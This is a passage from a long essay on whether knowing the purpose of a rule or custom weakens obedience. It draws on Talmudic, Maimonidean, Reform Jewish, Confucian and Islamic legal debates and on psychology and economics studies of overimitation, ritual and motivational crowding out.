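Sidgwick wanted the case for secrecy to stay secret, but the rabbis of the Talmud, a collection of Jewish law and debate from late antiquity, openly discussed why God had not revealed the reasons for some of his commandments. In *Folio 21a* of the tractate Sanhedrin and the page that follows, Rabbi Isaac answers that God did reveal the reasons in two verses, and that King Solomon, "the greatest in the world", went wrong because of them.

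Two biblical verses restrict kings and give reasons. A king may not take many wives, in case they turn his heart away, or keep many horses, in case he sends people back to Egypt for them. Solomon decided that he could have many wives without letting them turn his heart away, and many horses without sending people back to Egypt. Rabbi Isaac quotes the Bible to show that Solomon was wrong. His wives did turn his heart away when he was old, and chariots were coming out of Egypt at six hundred shekels of silver each.

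Solomon accepted that the rules came from God and that the reasons given for them were true, but he thought he could achieve their purpose without following them. His reasoning was similar to that of a caller who skips a shiva visit on Tuesday because the house is full, although the caller is probably right that the visit isn't needed that day, while Solomon misjudged himself. A king who knows he may not have many wives, but not why, can still disobey, but he will find it harder to persuade himself that he is respecting the law's purpose.

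The story is weaker evidence that Solomon would have obeyed the rule if he hadn't known the reason for it. According to the Bible, he had seven hundred wives, and a king who wanted to marry so many women might have broken the rule anyway.

On the same pages, the rabbis disagree about how a stated reason affects a rule. The majority limited the king to eighteen wives. Rabbi Judah allowed him more, provided they did not turn away his heart. Solomon had reasoned in much the same way. Rabbi Simeon thought this reason so obvious that the verse would state it only to add something to the rule. He concluded that the king may not marry even one woman who might turn his heart, nor many women even if all are virtuous.

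Rabbi Simeon and Rabbi Judah disagreed about a biblical law against taking a widow's clothing as security for a loan. Rabbi Simeon applied it only to poor widows, because a creditor has to return a poor debtor's pledge every evening, and the daily visits would make the neighbours gossip about her. Rabbi Judah applied it to rich widows too, because he let a reason limit a law only when the text stated the reason.

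### Maimonides explains what God had concealed

In his *Book of the Commandments*, the twelfth-century philosopher and jurist Moses Maimonides repeated Rabbi Isaac's warning. He wrote that if people knew the reason for every commandment, they would say that God had forbidden something only for one purpose, achieve that purpose another way and ignore the commandment. Maimonides argued that if even Solomon made this mistake, ordinary people certainly would, and they could nullify the whole Torah.

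Maimonides later spent much of the *Guide for the Perplexed* (1904, in Friedländer's translation) giving reasons for the commandments. He reports that theologians disagree about whether God's commandments serve a purpose or express only God's will, and he sides with purpose. In *Part 3, Chapter 26*, he sets out to explain all 613 commandments, though he expects to leave "only very few" unexplained. Some need no explanation, since, as he remarks in *Part 3, Chapter 28*, nobody has ever wondered why the Torah forbids killing and stealing. He thought that the forbidden foods were unwholesome, and that the law banned pork mainly because pigs live in filth.

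Maimonides wrote the *Guide* for educated readers who were already puzzled by the commandments, so they would have asked about the reasons even if he had stayed silent. He also thought that explanation has to stop at a certain level of detail. He points out that people who ask why an offering consists of seven lambs and not eight would ask the same question about eight. The law had to fix some number, so knowing what sacrifice is for gives a worshipper no reason to offer six lambs instead.

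Above all, he held that the commandments demand "unreserved obedience" whether or not people understand their purposes, as the American rabbi Kaufmann Kohler (1907) quotes him in *The Origin and Function of Ceremonies in Judaism*.

Maimonides's account of sacrifice was hard to reconcile with this position. In *Part 3, Chapter 32*, he argues that God changed people's habits gradually, just as he works gradually in nature. The Israelites could not imagine worship without altars, so God let them go on sacrificing, but only to him. If so, sacrifice was a concession to people who had died long before Maimonides was born. He did not conclude that the obligation to sacrifice had lapsed, because he counted the permanence of the law among the articles of Jewish faith. A reader who accepted his history but not that article could easily conclude that the obligation had ended.

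### The dietary laws and the Pittsburgh Platform

In November 1885, American Reform rabbis meeting near Pittsburgh applied this conclusion to much more than sacrifice. Their declaration, reprinted in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Pittsburgh Platform*, describes the laws of Moses as "a system of training the Jewish people for its mission" in ancient Palestine. They accepted only the moral laws as binding and kept only ceremonies that "elevate and sanctify our lives". They rejected the rules on diet, priestly purity and dress, which they traced to ideas "entirely foreign to our present mental and spiritual state".

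This looks like a clear case of people explaining a custom and then giving it up. Kohler, who called the conference and wrote the first draft, later said that Reform Jews have to find out the origin and purpose of each ceremony to learn whether it still serves a religious function or has become an "empty shell". He argued that the dietary laws had begun as rules for priests, since Hindu, Persian, Babylonian and Egyptian priests were forbidden the same kinds of animals. The Torah, he said, extended these rules to a whole people to make it holy. He concluded that the laws no longer gave modern Jews any sense of priestly holiness and so were "dead and buried for us".

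But Kohler found equally awkward origins for customs he was willing to keep. He traced the Kaddish, a prayer that mourners recite, to fear of purgatory, and the yearly commemoration of a death to fear that the unlucky date would bring another. He called both un-Jewish in origin, but he observed that nothing appealed to Jews more, and he saw some good in the growing emphasis on the Kaddish. If learning a custom's origin were enough to end it, the Kaddish should have been abandoned like the dietary laws. The main difference seems to be that his congregants still wanted to say it.

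The timing also suggests that the explanation justified a decision many people had already made. Sarna (1987) reports in *New Light on the Pittsburgh Platform of 1885* that Kohler's opening address dwelt on religious indifference and young people's estrangement from Judaism. Kohler told the rabbis that they could not afford to look like rebels and traitors "because we transgress these laws on principle". His listeners had therefore already stopped keeping at least some of the laws, and he wanted a declaration showing that they had acted from conviction. Sarna also notes that neither the main association of Reform rabbis nor the union of their congregations ever formally adopted the Platform.

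German reformers had been giving up observances for decades. The Jewish Encyclopedia's *Conferences, Rabbinical* connects their meetings with the new conditions Jews faced after being freed from medieval restrictions. A conference at Breslau in 1846 rejected several mourning customs, including tearing garments and sitting on the floor, and told mourners to stay at home for three days instead of the traditional seven. The rabbis declared that these customs had lost all significance and had become repulsive to religious feeling, but did not claim to have discovered what the customs were for.

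The explanations could still weaken the custom. A family that already found separate dishes for meat and milk a nuisance could put them away with a clear conscience, and its children might never learn to use them. But the explanation did not rule out a return to the custom, the way reflection was supposed to rule out a return to chastity. In May 1999, Reform rabbis met in Pittsburgh again to vote on new principles, which they could do without refuting Kohler's history of the dietary laws. According to JTA's *Are Reform rabbis on same page as congregants in urging tradition?*, these principles were more favorable to traditional practices than any of the rabbis' three earlier platforms.

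Traditionalists at the time replied that reformers had mistaken what makes a commandment binding. Alexander Kohut, a New York rabbi whose lectures had provoked Kohler a few months before the conference, called reform without the Mosaic and rabbinic tradition "a deformity". Lupovitch, in *The Skeleton and the Mummy*, pairs this with Kohler's question of whether Judaism was to be "a sacred mummy or a fountain of life".

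Kohler reports a more careful answer from the eighteenth-century philosopher Moses Mendelssohn. Mendelssohn thought God gave the ceremonies to hold together a people of monotheists in a world that worshipped many gods. But he held that they stay in force, even if nobody understands this purpose any longer, until God repeals them as publicly as he gave them at Sinai. Samson Raphael Hirsch, the leading Orthodox rabbi of nineteenth-century Germany and once Kohler's teacher, held a similar view in *The Nineteen Letters* (1836). He offered symbolic meanings for many commandments but compared the commandments themselves to facts of nature. For Hirsch, a law still binds when someone's explanation of it fails, just as stones still fall when a theory of why they fall turns out to be wrong.

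Kohler granted that this was perfectly logical for anyone who believed in a supernatural revelation. For anyone who did not, he called it *Hunde-Gehorsam*, a dog's obedience, a phrase he borrowed from the German reformer Abraham Geiger. He also knew the sociological explanation that such laws hold Jews together by keeping them apart from others, but he quoted with approval the English rabbi Morris Joseph's remark that this "is by itself no valid argument" for keeping a law. The two sides could therefore agree about much of what the laws had done for Jews, even though they disagreed about whether God had commanded them.

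### Xunzi on performing rites without believing in spirits

The Chinese philosopher Xunzi defended ritual in the third century BCE without appealing to any revelation. In a chapter that Seiwert (2025) introduces in *Xunzi*, he wrote that if people pray for rain and it rains, the prayer did not cause the rain. Merton later said the same about the Hopi, but he was an outsider, while Xunzi wanted his own tradition to keep performing the ceremony. In Xunzi's view, educated gentlemen perform it to embellish the occasion, while the common people think it supernatural. He called the common people's view unfortunate, so he was not trying to preserve it as a useful illusion.

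Xunzi explains ritual in general by its function. He argues that if nothing limits people's desires, they fight over the means to satisfy them, which makes everyone poor. The ancient kings therefore established ritual to share things out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*, he thought that the right way to live is right because it is good for people, not because Heaven approves of it.

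His explanation of sacrifice to the dead is more personal. Grief can suddenly make a son catch his breath while he is enjoying himself among friends, and the feeling remains frustrated if he has no way to express it. The rite lets him express it. He sets out food as though someone were going to taste it. When the guests leave, he sees them out, changes his clothes, returns to his place and weeps "as though someone had really departed with the guests".

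This son weeps because he misses his father, and nothing in Xunzi's theory gives him a reason to stop. He doesn't believe that his father's ghost has eaten the food, and he isn't weeping to prevent public disorder. It is easy to believe that he can perform the rite wholeheartedly, but harder to believe that an official can lead prayers in a drought wholeheartedly while thinking of them as decoration, unless the farmers' fear moves him too. Xunzi was also describing how a gentleman ought to behave after years of training, and he offers no evidence of how many did.

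The earlier philosopher Mozi gave spirits a larger role in guiding conduct. Macmillan's *Mozi and Xunzi on Divine Response* includes his warning that people must act sincerely even in deep valleys and dark forests, because ghosts and spirits will see them there. A traveller who leaves a stranger's purse alone for this reason would lose that reason if Xunzi persuaded him.

### Worship and trade in Islamic law

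Muslim jurists asked which rules people should try to explain. The Andalusian jurist al-Shatibi, who died in 1388, held that God laid down the whole law for the benefit of human beings, in this life or the next. But as al-Raysuni explains in *Imam Al-Shatibi's Theory of the Higher Objectives and Intents*, al-Shatibi treated worship differently from custom and trade. He thought a jurist could ask what a rule about sales was for and interpret it accordingly, but that believers should perform acts of worship as God prescribed them, without looking for the reason.

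Al-Shatibi argued that explanations of worship fail to account for the details of its rules. Cleanliness, for example, does not explain the rules for how Muslims purify themselves before prayer, since a perfectly clean person may still have to wash, a dirty one may count as ritually pure, and a believer who has no water may use clean earth. Al-Shatibi accepted that God had reasons for these rules, but he objected to scholars who invented "wise purposes" for the times of prayer or the movements in it, because they were guessing and nobody could base any action on the result.

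Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century founder of one of the main schools of Sunni law, wanted jurists to look for the reasons behind all rules, "however difficult it may be". Malik, the founder of another school, disagreed, and the dispute affects zakah, the share of wealth that Muslims must give each year. Malik held that nobody can tell why the texts specify the amounts they do, so believers should follow the wording exactly. Abu Hanifa thought the amounts were there to provide for the poor, and jurists of his school let a herdsman who owes a sheep pay its price in money. Like Solomon, the herdsman departs from the wording because he knows the purpose, but jurists who do not profit from the change have approved it.

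Al-Raysuni thinks that al-Shatibi overstated his case, since the Qur'an gives purposes for prayer, fasting, pilgrimage and zakah. Al-Shatibi also explained some rules of worship himself. The Prophet told a companion not to exhaust himself with devotions, and al-Shatibi took the reason to be that exhausted people come to hate obedience. He added that the prohibition no longer applies where this danger is absent, thereby accepting the kind of reasoning that had misled Solomon.

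Kamali's *History and Jurisprudence of the Maqāṣid* describes a stricter school, the Zahiris, who recognised a purpose only when the text clearly stated it. Most jurists went further and rejected conduct that obeyed a rule but defeated its purpose. For example, a rich man might give his property to his wife the day before zakah falls due and take it back the day after. He would have broken no rule, and people who knew only the rule could not say what he had done wrong.

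Al-Shatibi wrote that thinking about the results of an act is beneficial if it makes someone perform the act more fully, and harmful if it weakens the act. A man who pictures the family his zakah will feed may choose a better sheep, while one who keeps checking whether prayer has improved his character may stop attending to the prayer. The advice is sensible, but people may have to think about the results before they can tell which effect it will have on them.

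### Keeping a reason from becoming an exception

Withholding the reasons for a rule prevents Solomon's mistake only until someone supplies them. The scholars who irritated al-Shatibi offered guesses, Maimonides gave philosophical and historical reasons, and Kohler drew on comparative religion. Without reasons, judges also lack guidance on how to apply rules to rich widows and to husbands who give away their property for a night.

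Giving several reasons for a rule makes an exception harder to justify. In the texts that al-Raysuni collects, zakah provides for the poor and also purifies the giver. A rich man in a town with no poor people can say that the first purpose doesn't apply, but he may still be greedy and need purifying. Solomon would have had more to explain away if the verse limiting a king's wives had also mentioned the expense to his subjects. But each added reason is another claim that someone may refute. A man who has heard that pork is unhealthy, and then learns that it is safe when properly cooked, may doubt the other reasons for avoiding it too.

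Teachers can also explain a rule freely while holding that it applies even where the reason does not. In *Sforno on Deuteronomy*, a sixteenth-century Italian commentary, Sforno says Solomon was wrong to think that a prohibition lapses when its reason seems absent. Mendelssohn and Hirsch relied on the same principle. Kohler showed that it has a weakness, because people who do not believe God gave the law can ask why they should keep obeying it.

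But Solomon's story also suggests an answer that does not depend on revelation, which is that people who want an exception are poor judges of whether it is safe. A driver who knows that the speed limit exists to prevent accidents, and who sees an empty road, still has a reason to obey it, because many drivers who crashed also thought the road was empty. Refusing exceptions can also do harm. Under Rabbi Judah's ruling, a rich widow who needs a loan cannot offer her clothing as security, and a lender may turn her away.

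The case for refusing exceptions is strongest when a mistake does great harm and is discovered late, as Solomon's was in his old age. It is much weaker for the herdsman who pays in money, because the poor man can say the same day whether he would rather have had the sheep.

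## Are practices copied more faithfully when their purpose is unclear?

Solomon knew what his rule was for but misjudged whether he could do without it. People who prepare manioc, a starchy root, often don't know what each step does. Some varieties release cyanide unless the cook treats them properly, and the harm from badly treated roots can take years to show. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose work *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses, argues that communities can pass the method on successfully without understanding why it works.

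A practice is causally opaque if people cannot tell from its steps how, or whether, they produce its result. A learner who cannot tell which steps matter is often better off copying them all. Suppose a step takes half an hour, and leaving out a necessary step ruins food that took ten hours to make. The step is worth copying if there is more than a 5% chance that it is necessary. A cook who becomes convinced that it is unnecessary will drop it, and her family may fall ill if that belief is wrong.

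Someone can know what a practice is for and still find it opaque. A cook can know that treating manioc makes it fit to eat without knowing how. A mourner who learns that shiva comforts the family still can't work out from this why tradition has him sit on the floor. So explaining a custom's function may leave most of its details as puzzling as before.

### Puzzle boxes with a useless step

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) tested 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary with two boxes that had food inside, one opaque and one clear. A human demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of the box and poked a metal rod into the hole underneath. She then opened a door at the front and used the rod to pull out the food. Poking the rod into the top hole was useless because a barrier kept it away from the food,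 but only the clear box showed this barrier. Each chimpanzee watched three demonstrations before its first attempt and eventually tried both boxes. Sixteen three- and four-year-old children at nurseries in Scotland did the same to win a sticker.

The table shows how often they poked the rod into the useless hole, as a median percentage of all the times they inserted it.

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
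|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees who tried the opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees who tried the clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children who tried the opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children who tried the clear box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees who started with the opaque box copied the useless step and mostly dropped it once they could see the barrier. Those who started with the clear box went on ignoring the step when they could no longer see inside. Each group had only six animals, but the result suggests that a learner who has understood a step does not go back to copying it blindly.

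The children copied the step whether or not they could see that it did nothing. Some children in a pilot study had said that the game was about copying, so in the main study the experimenter told each child to do whatever was needed to get the sticker and left the room, but the children still copied her. Horner and Whiten suggest that children pay more attention than chimpanzees to what a person does and are more likely to assume that she means to do it. In an earlier study, three-year-olds had left out a useless action when the demonstrator followed it with "Oops". So the chimpanzees copied more faithfully when they couldn't see what the step did, but this made no clear difference to the children, who are the better guide to how people learn customs.

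Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named this behaviour and tried hard to stop it. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless actions. For example, an adult would tap a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, then praise the child for saying that the feather was silly. The adult then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again with a useless step, and left the child alone to do the same. The trained children performed the useless step far more often than 62 children who had seen no demonstration. Those who had done best in training were just as likely as the others to copy it.

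Later the adult told each child that the experiment was over. He pretended to be in a hurry and asked the child to check whether the turtles were back in place. The children copied the useless step less often on one of the three objects, but they still performed it about four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration. In another experiment, he warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to leave it out. The warning made no reliable difference.

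Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically assume an adult's deliberate actions are necessary, and so form a false belief about how the object works. Others think the children have learned a norm. Herrmann, Legare and colleagues (2013), in *Stick to the script*, cite work by Ben Kenward in which preschool children thought unnecessary actions were the proper way to do something and made others perform them too. The difference matters for customs because a child who falsely believes a step works could stop once she learns the truth, while a child who thinks it is the proper way may carry on. The warning can't show which explanation is right, because the adult never told the children which step was useless.

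Both accounts may be partly right. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high levels of overimitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment, and casts doubt on whether social motives can readily explain it. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally, but preferred the kind ones once they knew of more than one solution. This suggests that people copy by default at first, and that their feelings about the demonstrator matter more when they see they have a choice.

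Researchers have found overimitation, the copying of useless actions, in several cultures but not in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* found that boys copied useless actions more than girls did across the cultures it compared. Adults copy such actions more faithfully than preschool children do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*. But the rate depends on the task. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* notes that many experiments with high rates used the same tool for the useful and the useless step, which may make the useless step look useful. Children in another study copied less when the useless step involved a different tool.

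### Treating an act as the done thing

Herrmann and colleagues distinguish two ways of making sense of an action. Someone may light a candle, for example, to find a lost object in the dark or to mourn a death. A person who takes the instrumental stance looks for a physical reason for each step, and assumes one exists even if she doesn't know it. A person who takes the ritual stance assumes that people do it this way by convention, and does not expect to find a physical reason.

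Researchers tested this on 259 children aged three to six in an American university town. The children watched a video of a woman moving pegs on a board, partly with a mallet, in a fixed order. Some first heard the experimenter say, "She always does it this way", while others heard, "She gets pegs up". The children then had a minute with the board. On a six-point scale of how exactly they copied her, those who heard the first sentence averaged 3.7 and those who heard the second averaged 3.1.

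The number of people in the video had a larger effect. Children who saw one woman perform the sequence twice averaged 2.5, while those who saw two women perform it side by side in unison averaged about 3.9. Children who had seen two women, or had heard that the woman always did it this way, were also more likely to say they had copied because they had to. Those who changed the sequence tended to say they could do what they liked.

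This is some evidence that people copy an act less exactly after hearing what it achieves. But no group heard a neutral sentence, so the word "always" may have increased copying while the talk of pegs had no effect. When the researchers looked at each kind of video separately, the wording had a reliable effect only for children who had watched a single woman. The difference between the videos was not statistically reliable, though, so this doesn't show that a community can explain a custom safely as long as everyone visibly keeps it.

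Herrmann and colleagues also propose that the ritual stance helps preserve the variety of customs around the world. When people copy a technique only for its results, they can replace it with a better one, and different groups may end up using the same method. When they see a custom as the done thing, they don't look for a better version. On this theory, explaining a custom is risky because people may start to treat it as a technique. The researchers regard the two stances as overlapping and a matter of degree, so a cook may follow her grandmother's recipe both because it tastes good and because it was her grandmother's.

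Opaque actions also change how adults see the objects involved. In *Adopting the ritual stance*, Kapitány and Nielsen (2015) showed 474 adults videos of someone performing either an invented ritual or an ordinary action on a set of objects. The viewers thought the ritual had left the objects physically unchanged, but they rated them as more special and more desirable. Kapitány and Nielsen argue that viewers see such actions as socially expected, not as having a supernatural effect. In *The ritual stance and the precaution system* (2017), they separately varied how opaque the action was and what 484 American adults were told about its goal. Opacity made the objects seem more special, while information about the goal did not. The goals were blessings and curses, though, which are very different from a sociologist's account of what a ritual does for a group.

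### Rituals that people use to get results

Brazilians use short rituals called *simpatias* to treat problems such as asthma, unemployment and infidelity. In a typical one, a patient might drink the milk of a coconut in a certain phase of the moon, spit into the shell three times and seal the hole with candle wax. People know what the ritual is for, but the steps don't show how it could work. Legare and Souza (2012), in *Evaluating ritual efficacy*, asked how people judge how effective such a ritual is when they can't judge its mechanism.

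In Belo Horizonte, 80 adults rated pairs of *simpatias*, written to differ in one feature, from 1 (effective) to 10 (ineffective). A version with more steps averaged 4.4, compared with 6.3 for a shorter one, and more repetition had a similar effect. People also rated a ritual as more effective if it had to be performed at a set time. Six other features, including the number of ingredients, made no reliable difference. In a further study, 68 American students rated *simpatias* as largely ineffective, with an average of 8.2, but still rated those with more steps and more repetition as slightly more effective.

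If people think that longer rituals are stronger, they have a reason to keep every step and perhaps to add some. This loyalty differs from the kind the ritual stance describes because it is instrumental. A woman who performs a *simpatia* for her asthma wants to breathe more easily. Because she doesn't know what each step does, she has a reason to leave them all unchanged while she believes the ritual works, but she may abandon the whole ritual if an inhaler works better.

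### Improving a wheel without understanding it

It is hard to see how people could have developed the manioc cooks' method without understanding it. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* critically examines a pair of experiments, one of which, in Lille, tested whether people can develop a technique this way. Researchers asked 140 people, mostly university students, to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. The participants worked in 28 chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two designs and their speeds.

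In half the chains, this was all they passed on. The average speed of the final design rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first person to 146 for the fifth, against a maximum of about 154. Each participant also predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first people in the chains got 4.6 right on average and the last got 4.5, so their understanding of the wheel had not improved along with its speed.

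In the other chains, each person also wrote down a theory for the next. These wheels improved at about the same rate, and understanding hardly changed. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and whether the wheel is heavier on one side. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 32 got one that covered only one of these factors, six got one that covered both, and 18 got one that was irrelevant. Those whose theory covered one factor tried a narrower range of designs. They understood that factor better than people who had inherited no theory, but understood the other factor worse.

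The same could happen to a custom with several functions. A congregation that has heard that shiva is for company might replace the week with one large gathering, and lose whatever the remaining days did for the family. But the theories in Lille were beginners' guesses, limited to 340 characters, and a careful account of a custom might do better. Participants also saw the wheel's speed after each attempt, whereas a village that shortens its mourning period has no comparable measure of the result. The improvement depended on people changing what they inherited, so the experiment is not evidence that exact copying is beneficial.

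Researchers still disagree about how much understanding contributes. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* mentions a second study with the same basic set-up, which found that understanding did help people improve their results. What a teacher passes on also matters. In *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy*, learners given a rule of thumb produced more varied solutions than those given a finished solution.

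### Copying a step and keeping a custom

The experiments measured how exactly people copied an action soon after seeing it, when they had almost nothing to gain by leaving a step out. A child who pulls out a useless bolt loses a few seconds and affects nobody else, whereas a household that stays off the reef for two months every year gives up fish that it could take at night. The experiments did not measure whether people keep a costly rule like this for years, or whether they feel guilty about breaking it. Exact copying does not guarantee lasting commitment, since someone may follow every step of a funeral and never visit a mourner again.

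The participants were also learning something new, whereas people who hear a custom explained have usually practised it since childhood. None of these researchers explained the function of an existing custom to some of the people who kept it and later checked who still did.

An unclear purpose helps preserve bad steps as well as good ones. Legare and Souza quote an Egyptian cure for blindness from about 1550 BCE, which tells the healer to crush a pig's eyes with mineral eye salve, red lead and honey, and pour the mixture into the patient's ear. The cure has many steps and a formula to repeat, the features that Brazilians and Americans found convincing more than three thousand years later. Patients would have been better off if an explanation had made them lose faith in it.

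*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who know why a technique works can adapt it when circumstances change, much as the families of missing Israelis adapted shiva. A manioc cook who knows that soaking helps remove the poison can drop a step that is merely traditional. She also has a reason not to shorten the soaking when water is scarce in a drought.

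## Does calling a norm useful weaken the motive to follow it?

A manioc cook who learns what soaking does will go on soaking, because her own family eats the food. People who visit a house of mourning or stay off a reef at night do it largely for others. These customs depend more on moral motives, so it matters whether pointing out their usefulness weakens those motives. Economists have studied a related question, how payments and fines affect such motives. Either can crowd out the motive people already had for behaving well.

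### A fine for late parents

In 1998, private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, closed at 4 p.m. If a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child, but the contract specified no penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals at ten centres for four weeks. Six centres, picked at random, then fined parents who were at least ten minutes late 10 shekels per child (about $2.70). A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. After twelve weeks, the centres dropped the fine without saying why.

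The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high for the four weeks after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations. One is that parents had not known what the centre might do if they were often late, and they learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. Another is that the fine changed what lateness meant. A teacher who stayed late unpaid was doing parents a favour, which they felt they shouldn't abuse, but the fine turned her time into a service they could buy as much of as they liked. To explain why lateness stayed high when the service became free again, Gneezy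 and Rustichini had to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They also mention that a teacher already waiting for two children is hardly inconvenienced by a third, so lateness may sustain itself once it is common.

The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, and only the change in meaning counts as crowding out. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) call that explanation "intuitively powerful", which may be why people so often cite the study as proof of it.

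The fine changed what late parents had to pay without explaining why they should be on time. The centres posted a notice on their bulletin boards saying that some parents had been coming late and that they would now be fined. It did not mention that a teacher had to stay behind for no extra pay. Explaining this would have told parents what punctuality was for without charging them for lateness, and it might have made them more punctual.

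### What payments do to moral motives

The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported a similar result from Switzerland in 1997. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), 50.8% of the 305 residents in one survey would accept a nuclear waste site, but only 24.6% would when the question included an offer of money. In another survey, of 206 residents, the figure fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. These were survey answers, and nobody had to live with the site as a result. The residents may have felt that the money turned a civic duty into a deal, or was an attempt to buy something that should not be for sale. They may also have concluded that a site must be dangerous if the authorities would pay people to accept it.

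Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, reviewed 50 experiments with more than 26,000 people in 36 countries to see whether incentives affect people's other motives. An incentive can weaken moral motives and still increase the behavior it rewards. In an experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala, 192 German students contributed to a common fund. Someone who cared only about their own earnings would have given 25 units, but the students gave an average of 37. When the experimenters offered a large bonus to the highest contributor, a selfish person would have given 50, and the students gave 53. Contributions rose, but the part that self-interest could not explain fell from 12 units to 3.

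Bowles and Polanía-Reyes separate the effect of an incentive's size from the effect of having one at all. From the German results, they estimate that even a tiny bonus would have removed 21% of the students' generosity. The effect of having an incentive at all is more relevant to explanations, which pay nothing. Suppose a woman's sense of duty to visit mourners is strong enough to outweigh 10 units of inconvenience, and any payment reduces this to 8. A payment worth 5 units would raise her total reason to go to 13, but a payment worth 1 would lower it to 9. An explanation that weakened her sense of duty by the same amount would leave her with only 8, since it pays her nothing. So if explanations do crowd out moral motives, even a weak effect would matter.

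Incentives can also strengthen moral motives. Juan Camilo Cárdenas had Colombian villagers who depended on a local ecosystem play a game about a shared resource. Without any penalty, they took 44% less than the amount that would have earned each of them the most. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less than the amount that would have been most profitable after accounting for the fine. A larger fine made almost no further difference. Cárdenas concluded that the fine reminded the villagers that their choices affected everyone. Explaining what a norm is for could give people the same reminder without a fine.

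In another experiment, students at Hokkaido University in Japan cooperated more when they heard that others would be punished for not cooperating, even though the students themselves could not be punished. They seem to have been willing to cooperate all along but afraid of being exploited. In other experiments, people who had contributed little to a common fund gave more after fellow players merely expressed disapproval.

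Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think crowding out is common in the experiments but hard to measure in ordinary economic life. Researchers mostly chose games in which people could be generous, so there was generosity to crowd out. That choice is less of a problem when comparing the games with shiva or a reef closure, where generosity also matters, but the experiments still tested payments and penalties rather than explanations.

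### Practical arguments and moral conviction

Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, tested arguments with no payment attached. In three studies, 4,756 Americans read about a new technology, either crime surveillance or hiring software. Some read only a neutral description. Others also read an argument against the technology, either a moral one (that it was harmful, unfair or violated people's freedom) or a practical one (that it was expensive and inefficient). The researchers then asked participants how far their position was connected to their "core moral beliefs and convictions" and to their beliefs about right and wrong.

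Both the moral and the practical arguments turned people against the technology, by similar amounts. But they had opposite effects on moral conviction, the degree to which people saw the issue as a moral matter. Compared with the neutral description, the practical arguments lowered it by 0.10 standard deviations in the first study, which could have been chance, and by 0.15 and 0.20 in the other two. A drop of 0.20 would move an average person to about the 42nd percentile. The moral arguments had a larger effect, raising conviction by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations.

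This is the clearest evidence here that a practical reason can make an attitude less moral. But in the third study, people who had read the practical argument were also more certain of their position, and held a more extreme one, than those who had read the neutral description. A villager who learns that the reef closure protects breeding fish might become surer that it is a good policy while feeling less strongly that fishing at night is wrong. He would then have less to stop him from free riding.

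In the third study, participants also played a game with an opponent who held the opposite view. The two players chose from policies ranging from full use of the hiring software to none, and earned money only if they picked the same one. People who had read the moral argument conceded less than those who had read the neutral description. People who had read the practical argument conceded about as much as the neutral group, so their slightly lower moral conviction had no measurable effect on their choices.

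Kodapanakkal and colleagues suspect that thinking about money caused the lower conviction. People who had read the practical argument thought more about what the software cost, and those who thought more about the cost tended to have less moral conviction. If they are right, the finding may not apply to most accounts of what a custom does. The comfort that shiva gives a bereaved family is not a financial benefit, and caring for the bereaved is itself a moral reason to visit. The biologist who accused night fishers of taking their neighbours' food was describing harm to other people, and in these studies arguments about harm increased moral conviction.

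The participants were also forming opinions about unfamiliar technologies, and they answered soon after reading the arguments. A paragraph of text may have less effect on someone who has kept a custom since childhood. Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite an earlier study, Van Zant and Moore (2015), in which moral and practical arguments made no difference to moral conviction, though those arguments were very brief.

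Different arguments also convince different people. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* tested arguments against views that people already held. Moral arguments worked better on people whose views were based on moral concerns, and practical arguments worked better on people whose views had less of a moral basis. If the same is true of arguments for a custom, a practical defence of shiva should appeal more to the atheist employer than to a congregant who already considers visiting a duty.

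### The business case for diversity

Georgeac and Rattan's *The hidden dangers of the business case for diversity* reports that 78% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, said they want a diverse workforce because it improves the company's performance. Fewer than 5% said that it is simply the right thing to do. Georgeac and Rattan call these the business case and the fairness case.

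They then ran five online experiments, reported in *The business case for diversity backfires* (2022). Job seekers and students read a company's diversity statement and said how much they expected to feel they belonged there. The participants included 151 LGBTQ+ professionals, 480 African American students and several hundred women looking for work in science and technology. In each of these groups, people who read the business case expected to belong less than those who read the fairness case, and this made them less interested in joining the company. Men looking for the same kind of work showed no such difference. The business case made people worry that the company would judge them by stereotypes, and some expected to be treated as "the Black Engineer" rather than just an engineer.

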